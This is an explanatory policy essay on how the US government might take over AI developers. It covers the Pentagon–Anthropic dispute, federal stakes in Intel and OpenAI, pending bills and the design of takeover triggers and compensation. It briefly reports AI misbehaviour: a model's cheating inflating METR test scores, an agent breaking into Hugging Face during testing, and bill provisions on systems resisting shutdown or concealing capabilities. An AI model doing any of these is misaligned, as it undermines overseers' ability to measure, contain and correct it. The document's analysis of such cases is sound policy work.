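Few voters know what businesses pay for AI, so, as with steel, forcing the price down would win few votes. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate in December 2026 that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Sanders is campaigning for tighter control, and neither figure measures how voters rank safety against jobs or ownership. Still, the figures suggest that a politician has more to gain from restricting AI companies, or demanding a public share in them, than from capping their prices.

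### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has already tried to impose new terms on one developer. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The company's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

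The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors and gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies, to make it provide its models without the restrictions.

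The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to utility hold-up, because Anthropic had already trained the model and the government would have dictated the terms of supply. Hegseth did not carry out the threat. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. His department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

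Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, and it permanently blocked the designation under that law. The court accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish the company across the rest of its business.

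On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case involved a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court held that the department had skipped required procedures but that this made no difference. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation was reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

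This gives a company less protection than Thames Water has under British law, which requires a judge to be satisfied that the grounds for administration exist. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects a rehearing, because the same court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

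The government did not take over Anthropic, and the government's leverage came mainly from the company's other business rather than its sunk costs. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Still, Anthropic refused the government's terms and stayed in business, which a water company could not have done.

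### Shares for the state

The government has also been acquiring shares in private companies. In August 2025 Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign, and days later announced that Intel would give the government about 10% of its shares. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* gives the price as $8.9 billion in federal funding already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without them. If it had built factories relying on that money, this was hold-up in the ordinary sense, although Intel consented and the government got no seat on its board.

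By December 2026 the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS that the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress.

The US government may next take a stake in OpenAI. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that the details of a possible deal were not final. By July the stake under discussion was 5%. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into a public fund. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in the two companies. A person familiar with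 the matter had said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. It would do little to restrain the government, which would lose only $5 as a shareholder for every $100 it took from the company. If citizens received dividends from a fund, more voters would lose money when the government treated the company harshly. Spiller hoped for this effect when governments sold utility shares widely.

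Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Sanders, published in June 2026, that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and vote them. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate confirmation. Sanders says the board could block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The bill also tries to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, which suggests that its drafters think some could.

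The fund could spend 5% of its market value each year but could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends. If OpenAI were worth $1.4 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $700 billion, and it could spend $35 billion a year. OpenAI would have to pay $70 billion a year in dividends to cover that, because the other owners would get half. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms are not profitable. A board under pressure to pay the public could easily favour dividends over investment in the next model or data centre, much as politicians hold down a public utility's prices and let the network decay.

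In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that developers of advanced models would need a licence, that a new department could order dangerous systems disabled, and that violators could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Forfeiture after a violation is closer to a conditional takeover than the 50% tax is, because the tax would apply to every large developer however it behaved.

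At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, outside audits and security. These commitments by the companies give investors no protection against the state.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government stake in Intel | Completed deal |
| Government share of proceeds from approved AI chip sales to China | Federal licensing rule, January 2026 |
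| Excluding Anthropic from defence supply chains | In force under one law, blocked under another |
| Defense Production Act order against Anthropic | Threat, not carried out |
| Stakes in OpenAI or Nvidia | Talks reported with OpenAI, idea floated for Nvidia |
| 50% public stake | Bill, unlikely to pass a Republican Congress |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in committee |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement |

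Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes when they do. Sanders plans to bring back the superintelligence ban at the same time (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Trump could veto either of Sanders's bills.

House progressives have also drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports. But a promise not to rescue a company is time-inconsistent too. If a large developer were about to collapse, the government might prefer to rescue it in exchange for shares, as India did with Vodafone Idea.

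### Has a takeover already begun?

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization "has already begun", though he thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as its early stages. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute was an early dress rehearsal for nationalization. Altman has said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory".

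The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that Washington would bring AI developers into a voluntary national-security consortium as AI approached superintelligence. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* questions whether even that is likely, and considers Sanders's plan far less likely. Adam Thierer opposes all public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials who own part of the industry would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that broad taxes and general regulation could address the same concerns.

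Kalash's definition is too broad to show that a takeover is under way, because governments have long subsidized defence companies and controlled their exports without running them. None of the measures in the table gave the state control of an AI developer. But his concern about gradual steps is reasonable, because the history of utilities shows that a state can take most of a company's value without owning it. A government that is a developer's customer, regulator and shareholder has several ways to do this. Kalash also sees the opposite danger, that the state would be lenient with companies it partly owns.

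### One very large prize

The utility model fits data centres well, and it explains why a developer with a finished model is easier to pressure than one that has yet to train it. The utility model is misleading about reputation. AI assets become outdated so quickly that the state needs continued private investment to replace them, so concern for its reputation normally stops it from mistreating investors. This protection could fail, because a developer might one day build a system so valuable that the state would give up all future private investment to control it.

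Suppose developers' future work is worth 100 a year to a government with δ = 0.95. Losing that work permanently from next year would be equivalent to losing 1,900 today, so the government will turn down a takeover that gains it 300 but not one that gains it 5,000, like the utility regulator facing an unusually large gain. Now suppose the system can itself do most AI research, so the government would lose only 10 a year by driving developers away. The loss falls to 190, and a gain of 300 is enough to make a takeover worthwhile. The gain from a takeover may also rise as the government's need for private investors falls.

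This is speculative. Progress may be gradual, several companies may reach the same point within months of each other, and researchers may refuse to work for the state. If so, the government would still need private developers, and its reputation would still matter. But the government might break its promises merely because it believes the prize is real. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that took this literally might do so over a system that turned out to be ordinary.

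The possibility of a state takeover also affects investment today, because investors in AI rely on rare successes. Suppose a project costs 1,000 and has a 90% chance of being worth 600 and a 10% chance of being worth 6,000. Its average value is 1,140, so investors will fund it. If they expect the state to take over the project if it succeeds and refund only the 1,000 it cost, the average falls to 640 and they will not fund it. To break even on average, they would need to receive at least 4,600 for a successful project.

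American law protects roughly a fair return on a utility's past spending, which would be far too little for an AI developer. British special administration usually begins when a company has run out of money and its shares are worth little, but a power to take over developers whose systems become dangerously capable could be used when a company has just succeeded. Its owners might therefore lose the most when the state had followed the rules exactly.

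## Institutions that could prevent an early takeover of AI developers

A government could give itself the power to take over an AI developer whose systems have become dangerous, and promise not to take one over just because its systems are valuable. Investors would find that promise hard to believe, because the most dangerous system may also be the most valuable. The US government does not seem to have such a power, and none of the main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would create one.

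### Bills that stop short of a takeover

The closest thing to a rule on government takeover of AI developers is a single clause in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems and draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill doesn't specify who would judge that likelihood, what the owners would receive or whether a court could intervene. Congress would need to pass a second law before the government could take over a developer.

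Two bills from July 2026 are more detailed, but they would let the government stop a model without taking over the company. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
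| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An incident, such as a system resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Strongest order | Suspend a model's development, release and internal use | Shut the system down |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No stated limit |
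| Court review | After the Secretary issues a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| Compensation | None | None |

Neither bill has passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

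Researchers have not filled the gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests absorbing private developers into a project run by the United States and its allies if that project goes well. The takeover would then depend on the state's success, regardless of what the developers had done, and the state could pressure them to join by selling the best chips to its own project first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization as one route to a national AI project and leaves the lessons of past nationalizations to later research.

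### What utilities suggest

Anyone designing a takeover law for AI therefore has to rely mainly on experience with utilities. That evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a credible regime would need seven parts, and that each is likely to have its own weakness.

| Part | Utility device it copies | How the device failed |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable trigger | The insolvency test for British utilities | The state could influence whether a company stayed solvent |
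| A finding by a body that gains nothing from a takeover | Independent regulators | Governments could threaten their powers or, in the United States, fire their members |
| A fast court test | The hearing before special administration | The judge in Railtrack's case ruled within a day and did not ask whether the regulator could help |
| Lesser measures first | Letting a water company promise to fix a breach | Critics say Thames Water has gone on failing for years |
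| Compensation terms set beforehand | Fair-return law | American courts kept changing how they measured a fair return |
| A time limit | Special administration, which ends when a new owner takes over | Britain's rail network never returned to ordinary private ownership |
| A rule for changing the other parts | BT's licence, which needed BT's consent or an outside body's agreement | Parliament imposed a new tax instead |

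### A trigger that outsiders can check

A company's size is the easiest thing to measure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating AI by company instead of by model or use, and offers sample legal wording. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. An accountant can verify both figures, but they show only which companies to watch, not when one has become dangerous. Deaths and damage are also fairly easy to verify, but a government that waits for them will act too late.

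A takeover law would probably need to refer to what a system can do, which is much harder to establish. In June 2026 METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If a law had allowed a takeover at 40 hours, the model would have been below the threshold under one scoring method and above it under the other two.

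A model that cheats on a test has not done the task, but its ability to get round the test may be part of what makes it dangerous, so neither the lowest nor the highest score is obviously wrong. A government that wanted to take over the company could choose the highest score, and the company's lawyers would choose the lowest. The law would have to name the test and the scoring method in advance, and developers might then train their models with that test in mind.

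Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). OpenAI published its own plan for federal oversight in June 2026, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that the plan does not specify the thresholds, the measurement methods or the choice of assessors in enough detail.

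A precise trigger can also miss the case that prompted it. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

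A developer's conduct may be the best basis for a takeover, because a court can check it. The owners might lose control of the company if it kept running a model after a court had upheld an order to suspend it, or if it refused to admit inspectors. They could avoid a takeover by complying, but the state could still force one by setting a security standard that nobody could meet in time, much as a regulator can make a utility insolvent by cutting the prices it may charge. The law would therefore need to give developers a realistic period to meet any new standard.

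### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose a public body tests a developer's best model every quarter, and 1% of tests on a safe model wrongly find that the condition for a takeover holds. The developer faces twenty tests in five years, so if the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

With five developers, the chance that at least one suffers a false alarm is 63%, which is high enough that investors would notice.

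If a second body must agree, and it confirms half of the false alarms, the rate falls to 0.5% a quarter and the five-year chance for one developer falls to 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. A second body whose errors were independent of the first's would confirm only about 1% of false alarms. Half is a more cautious assumption, since both bodies would look at the same model and much of the same evidence.

The second body also makes it easier to miss a real case. If each body independently detects a real case 90% of the time, both detect it only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the chance of missing it rises from 10% to 19%. If the bodies tend to succeed and fail together, the chance that both detect it could be as high as 90%.

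Whether this is worth it depends on how common real cases are and how much harm each error does. Let q be the chance that the condition really holds in a given quarter. As with British utilities, E is the damage from a wrongful takeover and L the damage from failing to act. Requiring both bodies is better when

0.005 × (1 − q) × E > 0.09 × q × L

If q is 0.5%, the second body is worth having unless missing a real case does more than about 11 times as much damage as a wrongful takeover. If q is 2%, that limit falls to less than three times. Someone who thinks a missed case could end in catastrophe will put L far above either limit and want the state to act on one alarm. Someone who thinks the main danger is a government seizing a valuable company will want it to wait for both.

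A law could avoid much of this conflict by letting one body's alarm suspend a model for a few weeks but requiring alarms from both bodies for a takeover. The developer would still have an 18% chance of a false alarm over five years, but it would probably lose a few weeks of sales rather than the company.

### Who makes the finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether a risk is imminent, after consulting an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints. Each of the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

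The auditor and the Secretary have opposite biases. The auditor is paid by the developer and may be slow to raise an alarm, while the Secretary serves a president who may want the model. Requiring both to agree before a takeover would use one bias to check the other, but it could also give the developer a veto through the auditor. Having a court assign the auditor would reduce that danger.

Expertise is another problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the Act does little to establish the agency that would run the system. A weak agency would depend on developers for its information.

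A new independent commission would not solve the problem by itself, because the Supreme Court's 2026 removal ruling probably lets a president fire its members. It might be safer if the commission only certified facts and a judge, who has life tenure, decided whether to issue the order.

The government also gains from a takeover if it owns shares in a rival. Senator Angus King told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that public stakes create a "built-in conflict of interest" when the government writes rules for the companies. Kalash would put any stake in a public fund with limited or no voting rights, separate from the departments that regulate, buy or use AI.

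A law could also reduce the state's gain from a takeover by limiting what it may do with the developer. A court-appointed custodian could be allowed to keep the model secure and serve existing customers, but not to give the military new uses of it. In the earlier example, a government that valued developers' future work at 1,900 would still seize a system worth 5,000 to it. If the limits on use reduced that gain to 1,000, it would leave the company alone. Senator Sanders's bill would go further by having an agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. A state that must destroy the system has little reason to take it early, though a government holding such a system would be tempted to amend the law.

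### A court that can hear secrets

The FRONTIER Act would keep most disputes out of court at first. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to justify the order with "adequate evidence", but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. A court could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to consider whether the Act itself was constitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never learn whether the order had been lawful.

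This may be tolerable for a short suspension, but in a takeover officials could copy the model's weights on the first day, and no later ruling could reliably retrieve every copy. So a judge should decide before the state gets control, as in British special administration. The FRONTIER Act would let a judge overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. In Anthropic's case, a federal appeals court asked little more than whether the defence secretary's concern was reasonable. A takeover law would have to state a stricter test and require the judge to ask whether a milder measure would work.

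Some of the evidence would be secret. Since 1978 a special US court has approved surveillance for intelligence purposes, but it usually hears only from the government. Hearing only one side would be a poor way to decide a technical dispute, because the developer knows its system better than any official and could correct mistakes. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue for a party who may not see the evidence, although the lawyer cannot freely discuss it with that party. In an AI case, much of the secret material would be the developer's own code and test results, so a few employees with security clearances could probably answer most of the government's case.

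### Suspension first, and a way back

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consider increasingly severe measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one capability to shutting it off. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to describe any corrective action that could remove the risk, but the Secretary could suspend the model even if one was available.

Temporary measures can still be expensive. Suppose a model earns 700 a year above its running costs and stays competitive for two years. A 45-day suspension costs its developer about 86 of the expected 1,400. A provisional order, a final order and one renewal can together last up to 225 days and cost about 430, nearly a third of the model's value. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding each time. A government could therefore ruin a developer through suspensions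 alone and then buy it cheaply. To prevent this, any price the state pays should be based on the company's value before the first suspension.

A time limit on the takeover would protect an AI developer less than it would protect a utility. If the state runs a water company for a year and returns it, the owners get back the same pipes. An AI developer might get back an outdated model and a smaller staff, with no assurance that the government had kept no copies of the model. The law could require officials to delete the weights and let an auditor check the government's computers. But a secret copy would be very hard to find, so the penalty for keeping one would have to be high.

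### Setting the price beforehand

US President Wilson took control of the country's railroads in December 1917. A law of March 1918 promised their owners rent based on average operating income in the three years to June 1917, and the return of the railroads within 21 months of the ratification of a peace treaty. The government returned them in March 1920.

A formula based on past income suits a railroad, but a fast-growing AI developer may have had no profits in the previous three years. Refunding its costs would not be enough either, because investors in the earlier example needed at least 4,600 from a successful AI project that cost 1,000. Market value is a better basis for compensation. The law could use the average share price over several months before the first official step towards a takeover, or the price in recent funding rounds if the company has no traded shares. Investors in those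 rounds would have allowed for the chance of a takeover, so the price would be somewhat low.

Buying OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has sought would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. That price would discourage an early takeover, but it could also prevent a justified one, as British ministers reportedly hesitated over a £2 billion bill for Thames Water. Taking temporary control and paying rent would cost far less than a purchase. The state could also pay less if a court found that the developer had broken a safety order, but would owe the full price if the alarm turned out to be false. The reduced payment would give owners a reason to prevent the danger.

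### Who can move the trigger

The conditions would do little to restrain an official who could both change them and act on them, and the bills differ a good deal on who could change them. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it before it took effect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department would revise every year which companies and systems are covered. Sanders's bill would give the head of a new AI department total authority to define "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

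The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small developers from a sudden extension of the rules, but officials couldn't respond if someone found a way to build a dangerous system cheaply.

A better rule might apply new conditions for a takeover only to models whose training begins after the change. With utilities, such a rule could leave old terms in force for decades. AI models go out of date so quickly that the new conditions would cover most of the industry within about two years, which makes AI easier to regulate credibly than a power grid in this respect. The state could still use suspensions in the meantime.

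### What Congress cannot promise

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal or modify any of these protections, even by implication. Repeal is difficult when different parties hold the presidency and Congress. Lau and colleagues project that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But divided government may last only until the next election.

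A government contract can remain binding after an election, but the remedy for breaking it is usually money. *Winstar* showed that the government may have to pay damages when it changes a law it had promised to abide by. American courts rarely order the federal government to keep such a promise, and they generally do not block a taking of property if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. This matters less to a utility investor, who mainly wants money. Anthropic, however, refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models, and damages would not restore them after a takeover. A court might also find the profits expected from an unprecedented system too speculative to award.

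### Emergency powers as a bypass

A president who found the conditions inconvenient could look for another legal power. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. It is unclear whether this covers supplying a model without its usual restrictions, since the Pentagon only threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The president can also declare a national emergency, which activates powers in many other laws. Bernie Sanders tried to declare one in a Senate speech, but only the president can do so (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). The Commerce Department has already used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

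The FRONTIER Act has a clause against such bypasses. The Act's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. But officials could avoid the clause by citing a different ground, such as national defence or the company's unreliability as a supplier. The clause also covers only limits on a developer's work, so it might not cover an order to hand over a model.

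A takeover law could instead require any federal action that gave the state control of a developer's weights or management to follow the law's procedure, whatever reason officials gave. There is some reason to think courts would enforce this. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Several justices relied on the fact that Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and had chosen other methods. An explicit prohibition would make the case against a president even stronger.

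It would offer less protection against the gradual pressure that Kalash describes and *Soft nationalization* also predicts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable government rights to use AI systems. A developer that accepts such terms gives the government much of what it might want from a takeover, without a trigger or a hearing. Congress could limit these terms too, but a government needs some freedom to choose its suppliers.

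### Can security wait for a judge?

The strongest objection to all these procedures is that they take time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer becomes worried about its own model and plans to ask the government to step in if it cannot find adequate safeguards. While they discuss what to do, a foreign power steals the weights. The delay is a real danger, but taking over the company after the theft would not bring the weights back. The developer needed better security beforehand, which the state could require without owning the company.

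In most emergencies, the urgent step is to stop a system or cut off access to it. An official could order this within hours and defend the order in court afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. A takeover would be urgent only if the developer refused to obey or could not secure the system itself. Even then, a judge could rule within a day, though a good ruling would take longer. The law might let officials guard the model's weights for 72 hours, without copying or using them, while a court considered the case. If the court rejected the takeover, the owners would regain control and receive a fixed payment without having to sue.

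Some risk would remain, because a judge might be wrong or three days might be too long. But if a government could skip the court whenever it claimed urgency, the conditions would not really bind it.

### Would developers hide what they have built?

A developer that could be taken over after reporting a dangerous capability has good reason not to report it. Developers now publish their own capability thresholds. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that OpenAI's framework calls for stronger controls when a model reaches high capability in areas such as cyberattacks, and treats such controls as a precedent for state involvement. If crossing a threshold could also lead to a takeover, companies would probably set their thresholds higher or test less carefully.

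Compulsory reporting would help. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report under the FRONTIER Act need not involve harm. The advocacy group ARI proposes that companies confidentially disclose each quarter how far they have automated their own AI research, and report important changes within four business days. Employees may be a better source of information than either kind of report if they can report concealment without losing their jobs.

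The price of a takeover matters as well. Suppose a developer finds that its new system, worth 6,000, meets the condition. If it reports this, the state takes over and pays C. If it hides the fact and the state finds out, the owners get nothing, and otherwise they keep the 6,000. With a chance d of detection, reporting pays when

C > 6,000 × (1 − d)

If the state refunds only the project's cost of 1,000, the developer gains from reporting honestly only when the chance of detection is above 83%. The two bodies in the earlier example, which must both agree, would catch only 81% of real cases, so the developer would do better to hide. If the state pays 4,600, the amount investors needed anyway, a chance above 23% is enough. Compensation that looks generous to the owners may therefore also be the cheapest way to get honest reports from them.

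This works only if the developer knows what its system can do. The AI Kill Switch Act also counts it as an incident when a system conceals its capabilities, but somebody has to notice the concealment first.
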